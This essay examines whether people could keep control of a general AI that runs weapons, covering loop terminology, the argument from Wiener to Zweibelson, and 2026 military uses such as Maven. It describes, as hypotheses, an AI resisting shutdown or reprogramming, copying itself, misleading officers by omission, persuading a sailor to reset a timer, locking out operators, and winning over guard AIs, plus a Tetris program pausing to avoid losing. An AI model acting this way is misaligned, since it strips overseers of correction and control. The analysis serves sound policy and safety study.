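# Whether humans could control a general AI that runs weapons and reasons faster than its operators

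## Autonomous weapons, general AI and human control: the basic ideas

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, run by narrow software that recognises a handful of things and reacts to them. A general AI, by contrast, is a system that can reason and act competently across most tasks people do. Some writers argue that connecting such a system to weapons would end human control over them. They say it would decide and act too fast for people to supervise, so its conduct would depend wholly on its goals, which nobody can yet verify. Soldiers, diplomats and AI researchers use several of the words in that argument differently, so this section defines them first.

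### What makes a weapon autonomous

The usual starting point is Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can both "select" and "engage" targets "without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it, alone or as part of a specific group, as the thing to attack. Engaging it means using force against it, and one engagement is one use of force against one target.

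A fighter pilot picks out an enemy aircraft on radar and fires an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, which steers itself the rest of the way. The missile engages the target, but the department would call it semi-autonomous because the pilot selected that target. The same label covers "fire and forget" missiles whose seekers lock on only after launch, provided that crews follow procedures meant to ensure that the seeker finds only the target they chose. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Horowitz (2025) imagines a successor that selects its target as well as engaging it. A crew fires it where radio links do not work, its seeker searches for a target with a computer-vision algorithm, and nobody can overrule it after launch.

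A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives into its target. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect enemy radar transmitters and attack them. Its crew chose the area and the kind of target, and the drone found the particular radar. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the American definition. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 don't meet that definition because an operator flew the drone and picked the target, although the drone could keep chasing that target after losing the data link.

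The Phalanx is a Gatling gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. A person normally controls it directly. When more threats are coming in than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, in which it acts as an autonomous weapon, selecting and engaging targets faster than a human could. According to Horowitz, it has worked safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

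The meaning of "select" is imprecise, though. An operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. Selecting a whole class, such as every tank of one model, is too broad to qualify. Just Security describes a case in between. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the original human choice still covers what the drones hit.

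### In, on and out of the loop

A weapon can also be described by where the person stands in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and attacking. Suppose an armed drone's software classifies a vehicle below as a mobile missile launcher.

With a human in the loop, the image and the classification appear on an operator's screen, and the drone keeps circling until the operator approves the strike. If the operator hesitates or the radio link drops, the drone does not strike.

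With a human on the loop, the drone signals that it will strike in thirty seconds and begins its approach. The operator watches and can abort. If the operator does nothing, the drone now hits the vehicle instead of holding fire, whether the vehicle is a launcher or a milk lorry.

When the human is out of the loop, no one can intervene in time. Jamming may have cut the link to the drone, or the drone may strike within a second of classifying the vehicle, so the operator learns of the decision only after the strike.

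The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to the U.S. Department of Defense's categories: in the loop is semi-autonomous, on the loop is human-supervised, and out of the loop is full autonomy. The match is slightly inexact, because the department treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. They select and engage targets by themselves, although a person has the chance to stop them. The department also requires that operators be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, so an abort button is not enough if it works too late. Much of the case against arming general AI rests on the concern that a person can be officially on the loop but in practice out of it. If the drone's warning were cut from thirty seconds to one, for example, the operator would still have the button but too little time to use it.

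A weapon's place on the scale depends partly on how people choose to use it. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security notes that in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on every target, which puts a person in the loop. An armed force that keeps a person in the loop by choice can later remove that person.

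Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, would drop terms like "human in the loop" because they suggest that somebody continuously oversees each attack, which is not true even of many conventional weapons. He would rather ask who authorised the use of force. His objection is fair, but his question shifts attention from the person watching the weapon to the person who sent it.

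### The operator and the commander

The operator and the commander are often different people. The operator runs or watches the system, while the commander decides whether to use it, where and for what. On a ship with a Phalanx gun, the commander authorises using the gun to defend the ship, and the operator turns on its automatic mode.

Sometimes the commander is the only person in control. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside piloted ones, with the pilots overseeing any use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends into a war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft identify the bombers and launch missiles at them without an operator approving any shot, and the commander is responsible for the result. US policy allows this. It requires human judgment over the use of force, which the Congressional Research Service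 (2026) explains as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Once a person has assessed the situation and deployed the weapon, it may operate by itself. American officials have opposed the rival standard of "meaningful human control" because they think it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons get.

A commander can make this kind of decision only as well as they can predict what the weapon will do next. A Phalanx is easy to predict because it shoots at fast objects approaching the ship. Weapons that can behave in more ways are harder to predict.

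Under the American definition, an AI could not take the operator's place. The 2023 edition of the US directive dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed, but its glossary defines an operator as a person. The international lawyer Sari (2026) concludes that a human has to do whatever the directive reserves to the operator. If a general AI picks the targets for an otherwise ordinary missile battery, no operator has selected them, however carefully the AI checked.

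### General AI and embodied AI

Most weapons that recognise targets today use narrow software to do so. Engineers train an image classifier on pictures of ships or aircraft, for example, and it calculates how closely a new image matches them. It can misidentify a target, but it does not assess the wider battle and cannot devise a plan. How well it works depends heavily on the surroundings. Horowitz expects autonomy to come most easily where the battlefield is "cleaner" and the targets are enemy ships and planes. Judging whether a person is a combatant is far harder, and he thinks an autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test because it could encounter many different circumstances and targets.

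Armed forces already use general AI models, mostly for desk work. The Congressional Research Service (2026), writing about the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the applications. Unlike a classifier, one general model can do all of these because it was not built for a single task. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, partly over the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The American firm Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. A classifier can fail by mistaking a lorry for a launcher, but a general AI could identify the lorry correctly and still choose a course of action that its commander would never have approved.

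Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or weapon. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, but its recognition program is not general AI. A general model that drafts plans at headquarters is not embodied. The argument about losing control concerns AI that is both general and embodied. A model in a distant data centre that steers drones by radio also counts as embodied, because it acts through them.

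### Why the lack of an agreed definition matters

States have never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, but they have recently come closer. In September 2026 a UN expert group adopted by consensus a description of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems as weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, killing someone, without intervention by a human operator. The text is non-binding, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). A year earlier, the word "identify" was among the most debated points in a week of talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

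Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the UN wording leaves key questions unresolved. A general model in a command post might, for instance, read data from radars and drones, conclude that a vehicle is a missile launcher, and pass the coordinates to a rocket battery that fires automatically. On a literal reading of the UN wording, the model may be part of an autonomous weapon, because the test is what the connected components can do together. States might then have to put the model through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The American directive, by contrast, exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and advise would fall.

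If an officer at the battery has to click "approve" for each target, the model becomes a decision-support system, an AI that only advises. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI pointed out that an earlier draft of the UN text would not have covered such systems, although Israel had reportedly used them to inform targeting in Gaza. The model still reaches the same target by the same reasoning, but the officer's click could determine whether a rule on autonomous weapons applies, even if the officer has two seconds to approve and cannot check the model's conclusion.

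### Three ways of losing control

People who warn of losing control of an armed AI may have quite different events in mind.

The mildest loss of control is losing supervision of a single engagement, when nobody can follow the attack as it happens and stop it before it does irreversible harm. This has been routine in war for as long as soldiers have fired shells they could not call back. The damage is limited to what one munition can do, and whoever fired it usually had good grounds for predicting where it would land.

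Losing control of an operation is more serious. This happens when a series of engagements leads to a result the commander did not want, such as when drones keep attacking after a ceasefire or stray across a border and draw another country into the war. The U.S. Department of Defense tries to prevent this by requiring that weapons finish their engagements within the time and area that their commanders and operators intended, and otherwise break off or get further input from an operator. If this safeguard fails, people can still respond, though late, by grounding the remaining drones or letting them run out of fuel, and by rewriting the software before the next mission.

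Losing control of the AI for good means that people can no longer correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Preventing this is part of what AI researchers call the control problem, which is how to ensure that an AI more capable than its makers does what they want and stays correctable. The Pentagon's rules address this problem only indirectly. Before most new autonomous weapons enter service, tests must show that people can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That test is sensible for a machine that does not resist reprogramming, such as a gun, but a general AI might resist.

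None of these losses automatically leads to the next. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode acts faster than its operator every time it fires, but it can do only one thing in one place, so a lapse in supervision is unlikely to grow into a wider loss of control. People could also permanently lose control of an AI that has no weapons, since it might copy itself to computers that its makers do not control. The argument about general AI in weapons concerns how the first loss could lead to the others. If nobody can follow an AI's actions from one engagement to the next, it might take a whole operation in a direction its commander never intended. If it could also plan ahead, and its goals gave it reason to avoid being switched off, it might use the time before anyone noticed to prevent people from switching it off.

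## The argument and where it came from

The idea behind the argument is older than general AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) set out to refute the belief, which he thought most people held, that a machine does only what its makers put into it, so they can always step in and change what it does. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He first gave the text as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959.

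### A machine too fast to interrupt

Wiener used draughts as one example. Programs that learned from their own games already existed, and after ten to twenty hours of play they could beat the people who had written them. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to work out how any machine had reached its decisions. But the machine could finish its task long before they did, and then their criticism would come too late to matter.

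A way to stop the machine does not solve this, because people also have to know when to use it. Wiener compared people who lack that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot feel where their limbs are and so cannot stand up. An operator who has a working abort button but does not know what the weapon is doing has much the same problem.

Wiener's main claim was that if people use a machine that they cannot effectively interrupt, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they "had better be quite sure" that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". If the purpose is mistaken, they will not be able to stop the machine from carrying it out. Wiener recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it from a factory as payment for his son's death.

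He applied the point to nuclear war. He thought learning machines might well come to control the launch of nuclear weapons, and nobody could train them on real nuclear wars. They would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the scoring rules. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

Wiener argued that if a machine could do harm before people corrected it, they would have to specify the right purpose before starting it. He didn't say that they could never do so. He made the point with a draughts program, so it doesn't depend on general AI. The machine need not be fast in absolute terms either. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs at full output until unsold stock bankrupts the owner, who should have stopped it six months earlier.

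In one passage he came closer to what researchers now call the control problem. He wrote that people want an intelligent machine to be obedient, as slaveholders wanted their slaves to be, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

### From killer robots to general AI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" seems to have first appeared in a 1997 paper about war, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud used it for AI that could take a person's place in almost any military or industrial operation. He expected such AI to change far more than the "revolution in military affairs" that the Pentagon was then planning for.

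Gubrud was working on global security at Princeton by the time he took up autonomous weapons. In *How can we limit the threat posed by military robotics?* (2013), he argued that robot soldiers would need human-like AI to cope with complex places where people live. He also asked readers to consider advanced AI in charge of logistics, battle management and command systems. A fault in a command system could misdirect a whole force rather than a single drone.

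A year later, Gubrud's *Stopping killer robots* (2014) called for strict limits on autonomy in weapons. Gubrud quoted the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who had predicted that people would gradually move from full command to partial command to oversight as machines improved. He noted that some people already followed machine-generated orders, and asked how humans could stay in control of machines with superhuman speed and perhaps superhuman intelligence. He based his case for limits on the threat to peace and on human dignity and responsibility, so it did not depend on the answer. He also thought public pressure could bring the major powers to consider a ban, so he did not treat the arming of AI as inevitable.

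Adams (2001) had already raised the worry about speed in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the quarterly of the US Army War College. Some military writers were unconvinced. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, pointed out that analysts in the 1960s had also expected human performance to count for much less in future combat, and he considered such predictions exaggerated. That record is a good reason to distrust the dates in these forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about general AI, because no machine of the 1960s could have taken over people's planning and judgment.

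### Scharre: armed AI, but with people at the circuit breaker

Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, brought together the writing on weapons and on the control problem. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons. His chapter on machine intelligence presented interviews with defence officials alongside the warnings of AI researchers.

He thought it "almost certain" that states would put advanced AI to military use, as they had done with the internal combustion engine and electricity. He said it was an open question how much autonomy they would give it, and the people he interviewed disagreed. Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary then responsible for bringing AI into the American armed forces, told him several times that he could not envision general AI in weapons and called it dangerous. Selmer Bringsjord, who runs an AI laboratory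 at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thought such preferences would not matter. He said that if an enemy built weapons that worked on a faster timescale, the United States would build them too.

Scharre also identified three conditions an AI must meet to be dangerous: it can do harm, its goals differ from what people intended, and it fails to respond when they correct it. It does not have to be general. He mentioned a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell so it would never lose. That program was harmless because it could only play Nintendo games. Connecting an AI to weapons gives it the ability to do harm, so safety then depends on its goals and on whether people can correct it.

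Scharre did not conclude that people would lose control. He suspected that general AI might turn out to be a "mirage" and expected a growing number of narrow programs instead, each far better than people at one thing. That doubt looks weak now that armed forces use general models for much of their desk work. His other reservation is still persuasive. Missiles and underwater drones take time to travel, so he expected accidents with physical weapons to unfold over minutes or hours, giving people some chance to limit the damage. He saw no such delay in cyberwar, where he called human oversight "merely the illusion of safety". (In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he raised the possibility of a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can manage.) His remedy was to keep people in the system as circuit breakers, with physical controls that software could not override.

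### Zweibelson: from in the loop to under it

In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, the military theorist Zweibelson (2023) described the loss of human control as a sequence. The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to a future AI like the slow songs of whales. Zweibelson wrote that people today are mostly in the loop and sometimes on it, but that hypersonic missiles and drone swarms will push them off it, or "behind" it, where they can no longer influence decisions. He expected each country to accept this for fear that a rival would do so first. The end state resembles what other military writers call hyperwar, in which people may make almost none of the decisions, according to *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*. Zweibelson added a further position, "under" the loop, where an AI governs a whole society and its wars.

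He also distinguished between "witting" and "unwitting" people. An unwitting operator may be willing to work with the AI, and may still officially be on the loop, but no longer understands what is happening. The AI may be too fast to follow, but it may also be too clever or be doing too many things at once. Supervision can therefore fail even when the operator has plenty of time to press the button.

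Zweibelson made most of this argument tentatively in 2023, calling his article a thought piece. He considered general AI "decades away, if ever possible", and expected people to keep making most battlefield decisions for another decade or two. He also accepted that clever programming, or people with artificially enhanced minds, might keep the AI under human control.

Three years later, in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) was far more definite. He wrote that general AI would probably arrive between 2027 and 2030 and that ordinary military thinking could not contain it. Nuclear weapons, he argued, are terrible but do only what their makers designed them to do, whereas a general AI could change its own purpose and turn on its operators, perhaps without their noticing. In one of his scenarios, set in October 2030, the United States and its NATO allies switch on an AI defence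 network with sensors and weapons around the world. The leaders of 27 countries promise that only humans will make its major decisions, but a week later operators everywhere are locked out.

The scenario is fiction, and Zweibelson doesn't explain how the lockout happens. He also defines general AI as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every relevant domain, which most writers would call superintelligence. An AI that is only competent across most human tasks might think faster than its operators, but it wouldn't necessarily be clever enough to outwit them all. His conclusion therefore depends on a more powerful machine than the argument about armed general AI requires. He doesn't treat the loss of control as quite certain, though. He considers an international effort to limit the technology, and using weaker, trusted AI systems to guard stronger ones, but he fears that a stronger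 system might win over its guards.

### The argument, step by step

Between them, these writers supply everything that the argument needs. In numbered form it runs as follows:

1. States will connect general AI to weapons (the adoption premise).
2. Such an AI will decide and act before a person can follow (the speed premise).
3. People who cannot follow and interrupt a system in time supervise it in name only (the supervision premise).
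4. Therefore, nobody will effectively supervise these weapons in real time.
5. Without supervision, control depends on the system's goals, and nobody can yet verify those (the goal premise).
6. Therefore, these weapons will not be under human control.

Step 4 follows from the three premises above it, but only for tasks where the speed premise holds. A general AI might launch interceptors within a fraction of a second, then spend an hour planning the next day's attacks, and staff officers could read that plan before anyone acted on it. If the AI is faster than people only when firing interceptors, they lose supervision of the interceptors but can still supervise the planning.

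Step 6 needs a further premise. Even if nobody can verify an AI's goals, they might match its commander's exactly, and the AI might pursue them faithfully. The weapons are out of control only if we also assume that controlling a system requires good grounds for expecting it to do what one intends. That assumption seems right for weapons, since a commander who sends one out and is merely lucky with the result has not controlled it. But people can have such grounds without being able to inspect the AI's goals. For example, they might have watched it perform well in realistic tests, or have made most kinds of misbehaviour physically impossible.

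### Unsupervised but still under control

So people could lose real-time supervision of a weapon without losing control of it. Zweibelson mentions the car airbag as a simple machine that acts by itself. It inflates before the driver could react, and nobody supervises it, but its makers still control it because they chose in advance what would set it off and it can do nothing else.

A weapon run by a general AI could be in a similar position. Suppose the captain of a frigate, expecting a missile attack, lets a general AI run the ship's interceptors for two minutes. The AI fires forty times, and nobody on board follows any of its decisions. But the interceptors can fly only ten kilometres, a separate circuit blocks any launch at something slower than a missile, and a timer cuts the power after two minutes. Whatever the AI's goals are, it can do little with this equipment except shoot down missiles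 or let them through. The captain therefore keeps a good deal of control without supervising the AI in real time.

Someone who accepts the whole argument would reply that an airbag cannot look for ways around its limits. A general AI might persuade a sailor to reset the timer, or reach other weapons through the ship's network. This is a serious worry, but how well particular limits would hold against a capable AI depends on more than its speed.

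An officer could also have an hour to study each of an AI's plans, approve them all, and still not be in control, because the AI left out facts that would have made the officer refuse. This officer would be one of Zweibelson's unwitting humans. Making a general AI wait for people would therefore give them back the time to supervise it, but it would not guarantee that they understood what they were approving.

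### Which step each proposal denies

The adoption premise would be false if states kept general AI out of weapons. Gubrud's strict limits would keep it out if they covered general AI, and so would Work's reluctance if it became policy and other countries shared it. These states could still use general AI to advise commanders, as long as the advice did not in effect become an order.

One response to the speed premise is to require a person to approve each engagement, so that even an AI that decides in a millisecond cannot act until somebody agrees. Tom Dietterich, who was president of the main professional society for AI researchers when Scharre interviewed him, favoured this kind of arrangement, in which the AI informs and the person acts. He conceded that it fails when the task requires faster action than people can manage. Zweibelson discusses another response, enhancing people to make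 them faster, but treats it as hypothetical.

The supervision premise may be wrong, because people might be able to use a second AI to supervise a weapon they cannot follow themselves. The second AI, weaker but more trustworthy, would monitor the first as fast as it operated and stop it when it broke rules that people had set. People would need good reason to trust the second AI, so they would still face part of the problem of verifying an AI's goals.

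Other proposals would leave the weapon without real-time supervision but challenge the goal premise. They would limit where the weapon may go, how long it may operate and what it can hit, so that control would not depend on its goals alone. American policy already requires limits on time and area. Researchers trying to verify an AI's goals address the other half of the premise. Some of them aim for corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, and have studied it with a mathematical model called the off-switch game.

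If an operator can press a stop switch before the weapon does irreversible harm, the speed premise is false for that weapon. If the operator can press it only afterwards, nobody has supervised the engagement, though people may still keep control of the wider operation.

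## Whether states would connect general AI to weapons

The adoption premise is that states will connect general AI to weapons, but "connect" can mean several things. A general AI might run on a computer inside a missile, direct fifty drones from a ship, or recommend targets to a colonel who gives the orders. A state could let an AI advise the colonel for years without putting one in a missile, so evidence about one arrangement may be only weak evidence about another.

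### On the weapon, over a group, or at headquarters

An AI on a weapon has to run on a computer the weapon can carry. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training, would need a terabyte of memory just to load if each parameter took up one byte. It would also need chips, electricity and cooling to run. A ship or a large aircraft could carry all that, but a drone that a soldier launches by hand would have to use a much smaller and less capable model. A weapon with its AI on board needs no radio link after launch, so jamming cannot stop the AI from choosing targets. An operator might see video and a line of text about the AI's next step while a link works, but if it fails, people see nothing until they inspect the damage.

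An AI that directs a group of weapons can run in a command vehicle, ship or aircraft well behind the front, which has room for a bigger computer than a drone can carry. Each drone then needs only enough software to fly, navigate and recognise a few kinds of target. The AI needs a radio link to the drones, but the link can be slow and patchy. An order to search a valley takes a few dozen bytes, whereas live video takes millions of bits per second. If jamming cuts the link, each drone finishes its last order or breaks off, depending on its programming. The operator probably sees a map of the drones and their tasks. Nobody can watch fifty video feeds at once, so the operator has to rely on the AI to point out the few that matter.

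Computing power is easiest to supply at headquarters, because the AI can run in a distant data centre and reach staff over ordinary military networks. It is scarce even there, and in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), senior Pentagon official James Mazol called computing one of the department's biggest challenges because classified work needs secure data centres. The weapons need no new equipment, since people still send them their orders. Staff can see the proposed target, the alternatives and the intelligence the AI has selected for them, and they may have minutes or hours to check.

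An armed force could use all these arrangements together. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, imagines AI agents running a whole war. Some run on computers far from the fighting, and others travel with the drone swarms in case communications fail. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 drones attacking the first, an agent reassigns some of the rest. Agents at a higher level can move forces in from other regions or abandon a battle. The human commander gives the AI one statement of intent, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, before the war and no orders after that.

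### How well general models run machines

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examined what might happen if general AI were combined with advanced robots. They were most worried about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully, and carry enough computing power to run a general AI. They warned that a single software update might put millions of robots under the control of an enemy, who could use them to block roads or carry explosives to fuel tanks.

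Vermeer and colleagues wrote about hijacked robots and left out robots that states build for war, but their point about software updates also applies to armed forces. A state might buy thousands of drones with narrow software and install a general model later, and a rival watching from outside would see no change. The upgrade would work only if the drones' computers were powerful enough to run the model or the drones could take orders from a more powerful computer. Vermeer and colleagues therefore recommended giving a robot no more processing power than its job requires.

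Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, also wrote mainly about civilian machines. They found that armed forces did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat, and that such robots often ran on purpose-built software. They also warned of a "reality gap", in which models trained in simulation often behave differently in the real world.

General models have become much better at controlling robots since then. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, tested them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or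 fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. However, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. The robotics company XDOF has a test of sixteen tasks for a two-armed robot, including tying a knot and unfolding a T-shirt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, which evaluates robot software, reports that on the hardest tasks of another real-robot test, the best general model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the share would reach nine in ten within a year if progress continued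 at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The higher projection extends three months of progress to twelve, so it is much less certain than the measurements.

Household tasks are an imperfect guide to how the models would perform in weapons. Flying a drone into a target is closer to walking to a goal, which every model managed, than to loading a dishwasher. But nobody in the simulated kitchen was trying to deceive the robot or blind its camera. An enemy would interfere more than the testers did in another simulation, where the scores of all four general models fell when noise was added to the images or part of the view was blocked, as 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported.

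The models are also slow. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) calculated that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. The models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked. The models did far better when they steered a separate, pre-trained controller that moved the joints, but the best still scored only 54 out of 100 on navigation tasks with a four-legged robot.

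A weapon could divide the work in the same way. An ordinary autopilot would keep a drone in the air, and the general AI would decide where the drone went and what it attacked. General models can therefore be used in weapons even though they are slow, but their speed limits which decisions they can make.

### What general models did in military systems in 2026

The clearest case is the Maven Smart System, which headquarters use to combine radar, satellite and drone data into one picture of the battlefield. The American company Palantir makes it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in the war, which began in February 2026, American forces also used Maven to find the unit best placed to strike each target and to draft a plan of attack, including which munitions to use. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000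 by September. A Pentagon official credited it with helping the United States strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

That comes to about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Many officers worked at the same time, so each may have had more than four minutes to consider a target. But a staff that handles targets at this rate must trust much of the system's output.

Most of Maven is not general AI, but it included a general model, Anthropic's Claude, which let staff question the system in ordinary language (Al-Monitor, 2026). *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Questions about AI's role grew sharper after a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Defense One (2026) cautioned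 against crediting Claude with Central Command's core decisions, since Claude was one part of a larger system. It remains unclear how much Claude contributed to any particular strike.

Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Central Command used it anyway, and Olson wrote that replacing it would take months because it was deeply embedded. An armed force that adopts a general model for office work may find it hard to give up, even when its government orders it to stop.

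The Pentagon is also paying for general AI that directs groups of weapons. In January 2026 it offered $100 million for software that would turn a commander's spoken or written intent into orders for many different drones, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). OpenAI joined two of the competing teams, but its technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, not operate the swarm or choose targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, expected to work on the entire project, according to DroneDJ (2026).

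A model that translates a commander's orders into instructions for drones can in effect determine what they may attack, even if its maker gave it no authority over targets. If a commander says "clear the ridge", the software has to interpret that as an order to search the ridge, drive people off it or kill everyone there. The model's interpretation determines what the drones may attack if they carry it out at once. Asking the commander to confirm the translated order would fix this, but it would take a few seconds.

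Other projects give AI more initiative. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a system of AI agents for commanders. The US Army wants agents that hack its adversaries autonomously, according to documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). Such agents need no robot body and can work at the speed of the computers they attack.

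States have already connected general AI to the process of choosing targets. Whether this satisfies the adoption premise depends on how closely commanders examine the options that Maven presents. If they approve nearly everything because they lack time, the AI in effect chooses the targets.

### Jamming, too few operators and a faster enemy

Armed forces have practical reasons to go further, but not all of these are reasons to use *general* AI.

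Jamming is a strong reason to put some kind of AI on the weapon. The American company Shield AI designed its Hivemind software for places where an enemy blocks both satellite navigation and radio. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reported that in a test in Oklahoma, one large drone hovered as a radio relay while Hivemind rerouted smaller attack drones and redistributed targets among them without human help. But engineers built Hivemind specifically for this job, so the test shows that drones can cope with jamming without a general model on board.

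The shortage of operators is a stronger reason to use general AI. According to Breaking Defense, each drone now needs at least one trained operator for all but the simplest tasks. Ukraine makes eight million drones a year, by Lacey's count, and no army could find a pilot for each. The Pentagon therefore wants software that lets people "work the way they already command", in plain language, as quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). General models understand plain language well, unlike older military software.

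Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, expected Russia and China to feel this pressure more than most states because their working-age populations are shrinking. They added that authoritarian rulers fear their own armies and might prefer machines that cannot stage a coup. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a ruler who replaces generals with an AI has to trust the engineers who train and update it, and also the AI itself if nobody can verify its goals.

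The third pressure is fear of a faster enemy. Hill and Gerras quoted Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Lacey argues that even having a person on the loop would be fatal, because a side that slows down to let people intervene will lose its forces in that moment. He would still leave the decision to start a war to humans.

Fear of a faster enemy is a better reason to use general AI in a headquarters than in a missile. A narrow program can recognise an incoming missile in a fraction of a second, and a general model that needs several seconds to answer is useless for that job. But a staff may need a day to work out which two hundred targets to strike and in what order, and a general AI that does this in ten minutes gives its side a large advantage.

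### The speed race as a game

Each state's best choice also depends on what its rival does. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued that the advantage of acting faster would push states into an arms race that left all of them less safe. Opposing autonomous weapons could react to each other in ways that nobody could test beforehand, and each side would fear losing its weapons if it did not attack first.

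A simple game shows when states could avoid such a race. Suppose states A and B each choose whether to restrain their general AI, so that it attacks only with a person's approval, or to arm it, so that it can attack without that approval. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
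| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A is better off arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose an armed general AI is unreliable enough to hurt its owner. It might attack the wrong country or start a war that nobody wanted, so a state that arms alone gets a payoff of only 2.

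| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

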